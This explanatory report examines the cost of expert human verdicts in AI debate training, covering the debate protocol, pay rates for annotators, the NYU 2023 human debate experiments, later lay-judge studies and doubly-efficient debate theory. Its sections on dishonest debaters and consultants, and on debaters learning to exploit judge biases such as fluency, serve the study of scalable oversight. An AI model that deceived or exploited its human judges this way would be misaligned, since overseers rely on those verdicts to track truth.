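# The Cost and Sample Efficiency of Expert Human Judgments in Debate Training

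## Why expert verdicts are the scarce input in debate training

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for rival answers. A judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict on which debater has won, and the training process rewards the winner. The verdict is the only part of the game that brings in a human view of what is true. For questions in medicine, law or research biology, the natural choice is an expert judge, someone with professional knowledge of the field. Expert judges are few and expensive, and they read at human speed, but a single training run may require tens of thousands of verdicts.

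Debate training belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems when good human judgement is scarce. Much of the work in this field is about how a person can supervise a system that knows more than they do. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) instead define scalable oversight as the problem of reducing the cost of high-quality supervision. They note that recent models and benchmarks have required growing investment in subject-matter experts. They give the example of a system that writes complex software, where reliable labels separating secure code from subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive, so it matters a great deal how much a model can learn from each label.

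### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and each debater learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

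The judge's verdict in step 4 determines the reward in step 5. In the simplest scheme, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts each debater to make statements like the winning ones more likely. The reward depends only on the verdict, so truth affects training only to the extent that the judge's verdicts track it. The hope that they do rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim, which could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

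"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or February temperatures. The possible points and counterpoints form a large tree, and each debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong and pick their best move at every turn, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can get some evidence of which of two professional Go players is better by seeing who wins a single game.

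A mathematical example shows how much debate can reduce the judge's work. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers lie below a very large number, and must also state the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent points to it. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers this takes about n rounds, and the judge does some addition and one primality test. Irving and colleagues generalise the point with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to reasonably quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP when a single system presents the evidence. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle anything in the class PSPACE, which is believed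 to be much larger. PSPACE covers all problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation runs. Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy, since no one expects practical machine learning to reach optimal play on all such problems.

In the 2018 design, a trained system can stop after step 2 and simply answer, so it needs verdicts only during training. But a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, needs one debate per action, so a task of 30 actions would require 30 verdicts.

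### Human feedback, reward models and consultancy

Debate extends reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique AI developers already use widely. Usually, a person picks the better of two model outputs, and training makes outputs like it more frequent. The person only has to recognise a good output, not produce one. Irving and colleagues mention a simulated robot doing a backflip, which no human could steer joint by joint but anyone can judge by eye. The technique can fail when a bad output looks good, as when a legal memo cites a real case for something the court never held. In debate, the human still chooses between two options, but there is also an opponent with a reason to point out the flaw.

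People cannot compare every output that a model produces during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer. It gives each output a score. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score as many new outputs as the run needs, using only computing time. In debate, a judge model can similarly give verdicts in place of a human. Irving and colleagues proposed one in 2018 because human time is expensive, and argued that it could learn from less data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

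Consultancy is the usual baseline for debate. A single system, the consultant, argues for one answer unopposed, and the judge accepts or rejects that answer. Experimenters typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Consultancy gives the judge an equally capable advocate and removes only the opponent, so the gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy measures what opposition contributes. The comparison also matters for the budget, because a debate gives the judge two sides to read instead of one, and the extra reading is worthwhile only if it makes verdicts more accurate or quicker to reach.

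### A formula for the bill

The expert labour in a training run has a simple price:

C = N × f × t × w

Here C is the total cost, N the number of debates in the run, f the share of them that an expert judges, t the hours an expert spends on one verdict, and w the expert's hourly pay. The formula leaves out the costs of computing and recruitment, and the fees of whoever supplies the experts.

In a hypothetical run of 50,000 debates, where each verdict takes 15 minutes and experts earn $100 an hour, having experts judge every debate would take 12,500 hours and cost $1.25 million. Having them judge 1% of the debates would take 125 hours and cost $12,500. A large AI developer could easily afford the higher sum, but an academic group could not. Repeating the run twenty times with different settings and full expert judging would cost the developer $25 million.

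Time may be a tighter limit than money. Careful reading tires people, and *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), a study in which annotators looked for contradictions between peer reviews of the same paper, capped their work at six hours a day. Under that cap, 12,500 hours would take about 2,080 working days. A panel of 50 experts would need about eight weeks, and debate training would have to wait for their verdicts.

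### What experts earn

The example's rate of $100 an hour is realistic. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of two ways of grading written work, the data company Snorkel AI typically paid the annotators it recruited $100 to $150 an hour, depending on seniority and practice area. Other annotators worked pro bono through their law firms. At Snorkel's rates, the hypothetical run costs $1.25 million to $1.88 million if an expert judges every debate. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, also reports that platforms such as Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories, offer professionals $100 an hour or more to review AI-generated work.

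Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes the work of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now tests models through Mercor with cases from her own practice. Mercor's experts grade the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria they write with colleagues in their field, and the grades feed back into training. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor advertises higher rates for physicians, at $110 to $250 an hour, than for lawyers, at $60 to $150. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives the same $250 maximum for a dermatologist.

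The evidence on pay for doctoral-level scientists is thinner. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that one company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer questions like those it had given biology PhDs, and that each question took about two hours. The highest rates come from recruiters' advertisements that Bloomberg collected. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* relays rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics.

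Recruiters advertise the rates they hope will attract applicants, and averages are lower. In January 2026, Mercor claimed an average of $86 an hour on its site, with listings from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*). Dagens PS, writing after June 2026, found an average of $111 on the site. Expert pay may have risen by more than a quarter within months, or Mercor may have shifted its recruiting towards better-paid professions, but the two averages don't show which.

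Builders of academic datasets often pay much less. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation in Chinese and English, paid the legal experts who validated its automated judges the equivalent of $40 to $60 an hour. *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean legal dataset, paid the legal experts who revised and evaluated its questions about $30 an hour, roughly four times the Korean minimum wage. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) paid graders with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject $35 an hour, but had three people grade each item. If each grader takes as long as a single expert would, the three together cost $105 for each hour of expert time they replace.

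The table applies these rates to the hypothetical run of 50,000 debates at 15 minutes each, with one judge per debate. The rates come from grading, checking and correcting, which are the closest work to judging debates that has a known price.

| Judge | Hourly pay | Expert judges every debate | Expert judges 1% | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean legal expert | about $30 | $375,000 | $3,750 | *KoBLEX* |
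| Graduate in the subject | $35 | $437,500 | $4,375 | *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* |
| Legal expert, Chinese and English material | $40–60 | $500,000–750,000 | $5,000–7,500 | *DLawBench* |
| Physician (advertised) | $110–250 | $1.38–3.13 million | $13,750–31,250 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicist (advertised) | $170 | $2.13 million | $21,250 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorney (advertised) | $400 | $5 million | $50,000 | PYMNTS |

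Researchers who design debate training can do little to lower experts' hourly rates, because experts have other work and its pay sets a floor. A physician quoted by Dagens PS says that his hourly rate at Mercor matches his salary as a doctor. *ProfBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks with expert-written grading criteria, often paid experts more per hour than full-time jobs in their fields, to attract the best-qualified people. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand from AI laboratories is three to four times what his company can supply. He has a commercial interest in calling experts scarce, but the rates on offer are consistent with his claim.

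### Inspection, number and accuracy

"Making expert judgement go further" can mean improving any of three quantities, and a method that improves one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

The hours per verdict, t, depend largely on how much a judge must inspect in each debate. Theorists use the term query complexity for the number of pieces of a debate or its evidence that a judge has to look at to decide correctly. The time varies widely with the task. KoBLEX estimated two and a half hours for 80 short items, or under two minutes each. Annotators in *When Reviews Disagree* took 30 to 40 minutes per pair of reviews. Their task is perhaps closer to judging a debate, since they had to compare two conflicting technical texts, find the evidence for each contradiction and explain it. At that pace and $100 an hour, the hypothetical run would cost $2.5 million to $3.3 million. A task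 in *ProfBench* took 10 to 20 hours, but that included writing the question and its grading criteria, which a debate judge would not have to do.

The number of expert verdicts in a run is N × f. How much a developer gains from them depends on sample efficiency, the accuracy or training progress gained per expert verdict. Collecting all the verdicts before training starts is unlikely to work, because debaters in training keep finding arguments that no one has yet judged. As Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a learned model of human judgement is accurate only where it has applicable data, so the questions for people have to change as the system learns new behaviour.

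The cost formula leaves out accuracy, the chance that a given verdict is correct, so a wrong verdict costs as much as a right one. The amount a judge inspects doesn't determine accuracy either, as the one experiment in the 2018 debate paper shows. The judge was a small image classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it. It saw the same number of pixels in both conditions, and the gain came from who chose them.

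Training needs far more verdicts when the judge is less accurate. If a judge picks the honest debater over a dishonest one with probability p, and the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, the honest debater's average reward is 2p − 1. That is 0.8 for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 0.2 for one who is right 60% of the time. Because the weaker judge's signal is both smaller and noisier, training would need about 43 times as many of that judge's verdicts to measure the advantage of honesty with the same relative precision. This assumes that mistakes are random. Consistent mistakes are worse because collecting more verdicts doesn't average them out. For example, debaters will learn fluency if the judge always favours the more fluent speaker.

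Most proposals for saving expert time try to lower t or f. Shorter checks lower t by changing the rules so that the judge has less to inspect before reaching a sound verdict. Mixed labels lower f by combining a few expert verdicts with many cheap labels, which are less reliable verdicts from non-experts or small models. Distillation trains a judge model to reproduce expert verdicts so that it can replace experts on new debates. With spot-checks, a cheaper judge decides every debate, and an expert judges only a sample to test or correct the first verdicts.

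### Knowing a field and judging a debate

All four strategies use expert verdicts, either as a target to approximate or as a check, but a professional qualification is weaker evidence that a verdict is reliable than it seems. *ProfBench* used annotators with doctorates, MBAs or comparable experience, yet reviewers marked 41.4% of the annotators' grading criteria as needing improvement at some stage. In some fields, experts do not share a standard. Foody told CNN that Mercor had hired writers from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to make a model funnier, but found that people disagree about what is funny. Developers may also pay professional rates for verdicts that come from an AI. Mint reports that Mercor requires time-tracking software, partly because it had caught contractors using AI to critique the AI's work.

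Irving and Askell note that knowledge of a field may be quite different from what makes a good judge of debate. They cite evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also the finding that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. A judge has to follow an argument they could not have invented, notice when a reply dodges the point, and change their mind when the evidence turns against them. A cardiologist may be no better at this than other people, and may even be quicker to settle on an answer before the debaters have finished. These skills might carry over between fields even though knowledge does not, but Irving and Askell leave this as a question for experiment. If they do carry over, the best judge for a given budget could be a well-tested generalist who charges a fraction of a physician's rate.

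Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges" for debate, much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project did with forecasters. The project identified amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Part of their ability came from methods that others could learn, and a brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' results one to two years later. Irving and Askell also suggest using teams of judges, but warn that a team can be less accurate than a single judge. Three judges cost three times as much as one. If they err independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

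An informal trial by Irving and Askell showed that a judge's knowledge of the field still matters to some extent. Two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and a lay judge decided that the lying debater was the honest one. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't correct the misunderstanding because they couldn't see it. A specialist would have been unlikely to make that mistake. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout, which costs less than hiring a specialist but takes more of the judge's time.

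To tell a good judge from a bad one, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, but debate is meant to settle questions that nobody can already answer. Irving and Askell therefore proposed starting with checkable questions, and with people as the judge and both debaters, since the AI systems of 2019 could not yet hold a serious debate. If a judge is right 80% of the time, it takes about 100 verdicts to estimate that accuracy to within eight percentage points. At 15 minutes a verdict and $100 an hour, testing each candidate costs $2,500 before they give any verdicts for training.

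## What one human verdict costs: the New York University debates of 2023

Irving and Askell wanted people to play every part in debates about questions with known answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) at New York University took up the idea in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, collecting 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023, all with human judges. The "experts" of the title are the debaters, who have read a story that the judge has not. The judges are non-experts, so the results show what careful lay judging costs. Expert judges would have to judge better than these lay judges to justify their higher pay.

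### A story the judge cannot read

The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues used its hard subset, which contains questions that most annotators got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story but every annotator with unlimited time got right. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle. The stories are old science fiction and average 27,700 characters in length. Because the plots are invented, general knowledge is almost no help, and the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

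One debater defends the correct answer and the other defends the most tempting wrong one. They write opening statements at the same time, then take turns. Each turn can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotes from the story, which the software marks as genuine. A round so limited reveals at most 1.8% of the story. After each round, the judge gives a probability for each answer, comments or asks questions, and decides whether to continue. In consultancy, the consultant gets double the space so that the judge can get as much text per round as in a debate.

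Nineteen people took part: twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They served as both debaters and judges. Because a debate gives away parts of the plot, nobody could judge two questions about the same story, so each verdict left one fewer eligible judge for that story.

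One question about the story *The Cool War* asks why a Russian spy sold small arms to some Cubans. After the first round, the judge gave a 70% probability to the wrong answer, that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. A round later, the judge admitted having overlooked a mention of the arms in the honest debater's evidence. By the end, the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer, that the spy was using the Cubans as scapegoats. In a consultancy on the same question, a dishonest consultant argued for the wrong answer and the judge got it wrong. Michael and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often debates and consultancies turn out this way.

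### A price on each round

Michael and colleagues scored each judge with this formula:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge assigns to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the penalty for rounds, certainty in the correct answer scores 0, an even split scores −1, and 5% on the correct answer scores −4.3. Judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Scores are in bits, where one bit is the amount of uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

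The second term penalizes the judge for each additional round. A judge who is 80% sure, and whose confidence is well founded, expects to score 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2), or about −0.72, which corresponds to 0.72 bits of remaining uncertainty. Another round subtracts 0.05 from the score, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to reduce the uncertainty to 0.67 bits or less, roughly equivalent to being 82.4% sure.

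This threshold is harder to meet than it looks, because judges can't count on becoming surer of the answer they already favour. If they knew the next round would raise their confidence, they should raise it now. They can only expect their confidence to move in one direction or the other. For a judge at 80%, a round that is equally likely to raise confidence to 90% or lower it to 70% removes about 0.047 bits of uncertainty on average, slightly less than the penalty for the round.

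A developer could base the charge on what judging costs. If a round takes an expert five minutes at $100 an hour, it costs $8.33. A charge of 0.05 bits for that round implies that a full bit, the difference between a coin toss and certainty, is worth about $167. For a graduate on $35 an hour, the same charge implies that a bit is worth $58. So if a correct verdict is worth the same in both cases, the charge should be higher for an expert's rounds than for a graduate's.

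In the experiment, the length penalty affected only a judge's place on a leaderboard, since judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored. Debaters had their own leaderboard, which scored them by the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. They had no length penalty, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise have argued badly to finish sooner. Judges' probabilities can also serve as training rewards. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* sets out a scheme in which a judge who is 75% confident in one answer gives its debater a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one. A probability is therefore a more informative label than a bare win or loss, for the same reading time.

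### Debate against consultancy

With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The table gives the results for all four conditions that Michael and colleagues compared. "Bits per round" is how far a round moved the judge towards the correct answer, on average.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | Characters per round | Newly quoted characters per round | Bits per round | Average score |
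|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 1,319 | 362 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 1,004 | 402 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 1,188 | 127 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 926 | 169 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Human debate was the only condition in which a round gained the judge more than the 0.05 bits deducted for it. In the other three conditions, the average judge would have scored better by answering "50%" at the outset and stopping there, even though judges were right at least 74% of the time. The deduction for rounds explains only part of this. Judges in human consultancy lost about 0.2 bits to the deduction and about as much again to misplaced confidence, since a judge who is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% confidence would score −0.83 before the deduction. Judges of human debates were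 overconfident too. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, with 61% as much quoted evidence. The 68% matches the ratio of rounds, 2.7 to 4.0. But a debate round contained more text than a consultancy round, and multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, a reduction of only 11%. Debate probably reduces the judge's work by between 11% and 32%, since fewer rounds also mean fewer questions to write.

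The gain in accuracy matters more for the budget. By the previous section's reasoning about noisy verdicts, a judge who is right 74% of the time must give nearly three times as many verdicts as one who is right 84% of the time to provide an equally precise training signal. With the shorter sessions as well, debate would provide the same signal in between a quarter and a third of the judging time.

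That estimate is at least as uncertain as the ten-point gap it is based on. The gap is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04, and 0.049 after allowing for which judges took part), and the session counts are compatible with a true gap of anything from about zero to 21 points. Some of the gap may also reflect practice rather than the presence of an opponent, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy only in June 2023, when participants had already been practicing debate for months.

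When GPT-4, then a leading model, argued in place of people, debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. Judges saw through dishonest GPT-4 consultants 87% of the time, compared with 60% for dishonest human consultants, and an opponent adds little when lies are easy to spot. The sample was small enough that a true ten-point advantage for debate would be within the margin of error.

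### Errors that cost time and errors that don't

Judges gave about 24 wrong verdicts in debates between humans. Michael and colleagues tagged each of these debates with one or more causes of the error. In 33%, the judge ended the debate too early, either after a single round or right after switching to the other answer, which left the debaters no chance to reply to the judge's final reasoning. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use an important argument or piece of evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater did make.

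Stopping a debate early saves too little time to justify the errors it risks. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring judges to continue for one more round after the first round and after any change of mind. A round adds about 1,300 characters, which take a minute or two to read, plus the time for the judge's reply. A two-round minimum would probably lengthen only a minority of debates. If the rule turned all eight of these errors into correct verdicts, accuracy would rise from 84% to about 90%, but this is the best case because some of the errors also had other causes.

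The reason judges stopped early is less clear. Michael and colleagues had chosen the charge of 0.05 so that a judge at 90% would still gain from another round that raised their confidence by two percentage points. They suspect that the effort of judging also discouraged judges from continuing. If so, designers of a stopping rule for tired professionals should set the charge below the value of the professionals' time, or set a minimum number of rounds.

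A better honest debater could have prevented the errors caused by omissions without taking more of the judge's time, by presenting the missing evidence within the same number of characters. Correcting all eleven of these errors would raise accuracy to about 92%, close to the ceiling of 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimate because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Training is supposed to improve debaters in this way, but it improves dishonest debaters too, and the experiment can't show which side would gain more.

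Consultancy's errors are not as easy to fix. In 52% of them, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. More time might help a persistent questioner, but the judge alone has to find the truth, and a more skilful consultant would make that harder.

### From one verdict to a measurement

A session ran to about 1,000 words, which takes around five minutes to read. The judge also needs time to weigh the quotes and write questions, so 15 minutes in total is a reasonable estimate. At that length, a verdict costs $8.75 if the judge is paid $35 an hour and $25 if the judge is paid $100 an hour.

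The debaters' labour costs much more than the judge's. Each debater has to read a story, which takes tens of minutes according to workshop slides from NYU (2023), and then write several turns. The researchers held about three debates per story so that each reading could be used more than once. If a whole debate takes two person-hours and everyone earns $100 an hour, it costs $200, and the judge accounts for an eighth of that. The expert verdict becomes the main human cost only when AI debaters replace the human ones, which removes most of the other costs.

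Human debates are also slow to collect. The team averaged about 59 sessions a month. At that pace, the hypothetical run of 50,000 debates would take 70 years. The project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

Even finding out whether debate works takes many verdicts. To compare two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each condition needs approximately

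n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

verdicts. For 84% and 74% this comes to 256, and a slightly more exact version of the formula gives 260. The New York team had 154 and 96, which gave them only about an even chance of detecting a true ten-point gap. A gap of five points, between 84% and 79%, would take about 940 verdicts per condition.

Comparing two conditions with 260 verdicts each takes 130 hours of judging, which costs $13,000 at the expert rate. With human experts in every role and two person-hours per session, the comparison would cost about $104,000. Either sum covers only one question about one set of rules, so a team that wants to compare several time limits, quote limits or kinds of judge has to pay again for each new condition, before any training starts.

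### Experts as debaters and laypeople as judges

The New York experiment can't show what an expert judge would add. Professional knowledge doesn't help answer a question about an invented plot, and the judges began with no opinion to defend. In a debate about a specialist's own field, both knowledge and prior opinions could change how accurate the verdict is and how long it takes. The debaters' advantage was also narrow, because they had read a text that the judge hadn't but were not necessarily better at reasoning.

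The results are more informative about skill in judging arguments. Most of the judges had competitive debating experience, but their accuracy still varied widely. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Two judges of average ability would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of getting all 36 right. That figure overstates the evidence for skill, because choosing the two best performers afterwards partly selects for luck. Still, their record fits Irving and Askell's hope of finding superjudges.

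Michael and colleagues plan to rely on judges of this kind for future training. They would first collect hard questions from many fields, all with known answers. Skilled human judges who do not know the field would then judge debates between AI systems, human experts or both, and would receive continual feedback on their calibration (how well their confidence matches their accuracy). The researchers would train a judge model on the judges' verdicts. AI debaters would then learn by arguing against copies of themselves before the judge model, and people would keep supplying verdicts as the debaters improved and moved into new fields.

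The plan uses experts only as debaters, if at all, which lowers w in the cost formula, and it replaces expert verdicts with lay ones, which lowers f to zero. Lay judges are a practical choice because a judge who already knows the answer doesn't test the debate. But judges who don't know the subject become scarce too, because they gradually learn it as they work. The judge model has a similar problem. If it has already learned the answers in training, its verdicts may not depend on the arguments, and debaters then have little reason to argue well. Michael and colleagues suggest that training it on human verdicts instead of correct answers might help, but they are unsure that this is enough.

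In an October 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that models had turned out to be poor at both judging and debating. He expected debate to need many people in the loop and the kind of investment that developers already put into reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Human judges since 2023

Later experiments replaced the human debaters with stronger models and kept people as judges. Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported 88% accuracy for human judges of AI debates, against a baseline of 60%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied real disputes, on which judges already have opinions. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy for every type of judge, human or model. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of debates correctly, which Rahman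 and colleagues call comparable to their human judges' accuracy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed record of what lay judges cost. The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They kept 507 responses after removing those that failed an attention check or were completed too quickly, and removing some others to balance the groups. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, depending on the condition. The participants had no expertise in the ten scientific topics, which included nuclear fusion and mirror molecules. Each participant read a single exchange. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn.

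Debate raised the accuracy of 92 judges from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% after, a statistically significant improvement. Consultancy left the accuracy of 80 other judges roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but raised their average confidence from 57% to 73%. With so few judges, the difference between the two groups' final accuracies is not statistically significant, and the debate group also began with more mistakes to correct.

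The hourly rate in the debate condition was £16.93, so even a ten-minute session would cost less than £3. But a judge who is right 57.6% of the time must give about 36 times as many verdicts as one who is right 84% of the time to provide an equally precise signal. The New York judges had different questions, verified quotes and as many rounds as they wanted, so the gap between the two accuracies doesn't measure the value of better judges. It does show that low accuracy can cancel out the savings from a low hourly rate.

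Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups do better than individuals. They formed 72 artificial panels of three from people who had read the same debate, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time. Three independent judges with 57.6% accuracy should reach about 61% by majority vote, so the gain from tripling the number of verdicts was roughly what probability theory predicts. Discussion took each person another three to ten minutes and did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

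Their judges' confidence was more useful for predicting accuracy. Across the pooled debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. A developer could keep the confident verdicts and pay an expert to review the rest, but the New York judges' overconfidence is a reason to check some of the confident ones too.

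The results on judges' prior beliefs are the most relevant to experts. Among participants who began with a false general belief about the topic, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate. These were lightly held views on unfamiliar subjects. A specialist's mistaken view may be harder to change, or the specialist may be better at recognising the evidence against it. Carro and colleagues didn't test this, and no domain expert checked their statements. For example, their dataset lists as true the statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might well dispute.

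No one appears to have published a comparison of expert and lay judges on the same debates. With AI debaters, such a comparison need not be expensive. At 15 minutes each, 260 verdicts would cost $6,500 from experts paid $100 an hour and $2,275 from graduates paid $35 an hour.

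## Debate rules that let the judge check less: theoretical results from 2023 to 2026

The judges in New York read everything the debaters wrote. One way to reduce the cost of judging is to change the rules of debate so that a judge can reach a sound verdict after checking only a small part of the debate. Four theoretical papers, all co-written by Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, prove how small that part can be under various assumptions. None of them includes an experiment with human judges, so the savings are proven only for idealised debaters and an idealised judge.

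### Human judgement as an oracle

Three of the papers model human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory is something that answers a question in one step without showing how it got the answer. Here the oracle answers small yes-or-no questions, such as whether one clause of a contract contradicts another. A large task becomes a long computation in which some steps are mechanical and others consult the oracle. The fourth paper counts the bits of text that the judge reads.

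In all four papers, one debater defends an answer and the other disputes it. Most of the papers call them Alice and Bob. The protocol, or set of debate rules, must ensure that Alice can win if her answer is correct and Bob can win if it is wrong, in each case by arguing honestly and whatever the opponent does. Among protocols that meet both conditions, the better one needs fewer answers from people.

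*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But having experts read a whole contract for each training label would be too expensive.

Both the debaters and the judge can consult the oracle, but only the judge's questions need a human rater to answer them. Debaters use what they learned in training to predict what a person would say. The number of questions the judge asks therefore determines how much human work the debate requires. After training, the system needs no raters, and Alice's output stands unless Bob objects to it.

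### Doubly-efficient debate

Irving and colleagues' 2018 results assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem directly takes, and can still beat a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs far less computation than either debater.

In the basic protocol, Alice writes out every step of her computation. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it against the earlier steps it depends on. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the computation himself. The judge needs the same small number of human answers for a 1,000-page contract as for a ten-page one.

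The basic protocol assumes that a question always gets the same answer, but people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also treat the oracle as random, so each question has some probability of getting a yes. Alice must state that probability at each step. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw and predicts that three quarters of raters would agree that the flaw exists. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. If he doesn't object, the debaters jointly draw a random number that neither can control, use it to turn Alice's probability into a yes or a no, and move on.

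Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation, but the computation's sensitivity constant K limits their total effect. Suppose two groups of raters never differ by more than δ in their probability of answering yes to any question. Replacing one group with the other then changes the probability that the final answer is yes by at most K × δ.

K is 1 for a computation that outputs the answer to one question, and about 100 for one that passes only if the answers to 100 questions are all yes. In the second case, if the probability of each yes falls from 100% to 99%, the probability of passing falls from 100% to 37%.

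The number of human answers grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the computation. For a computation of T steps, K can be as large as T, so the protocol saves work only when K is well below the square root of T. The chain of 100 required answers is far above that limit. A review that averages many studies, each with a small influence on the result, suits the protocol better.

The number of answers the judge collects can be large even when it doesn't grow. In the written protocol, the judge collects 192 × d² × ln(100) answers, where d is 150K, rounded up. For K = 1, that is about 20 million answers to a single question. The judge needs this many because it has to detect errors of about 1/600 in Alice's stated probability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) restates the protocol with the same constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with Lean,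 a proof checker, using a slightly different protocol with different constants. They advise readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt.

A practical version would have to accept much larger errors. With a margin of error of ten percentage points, estimating the share of raters who agree takes about 100 answers. At two minutes each and $100 an hour, those answers would cost $333, about as much as 13 of the 15-minute verdicts in the hypothetical training run.

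The protocol also requires a complete argument that a patient person could check line by line. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Alice has to write all of this and Bob has to check it, even though the judge reads almost none of it.

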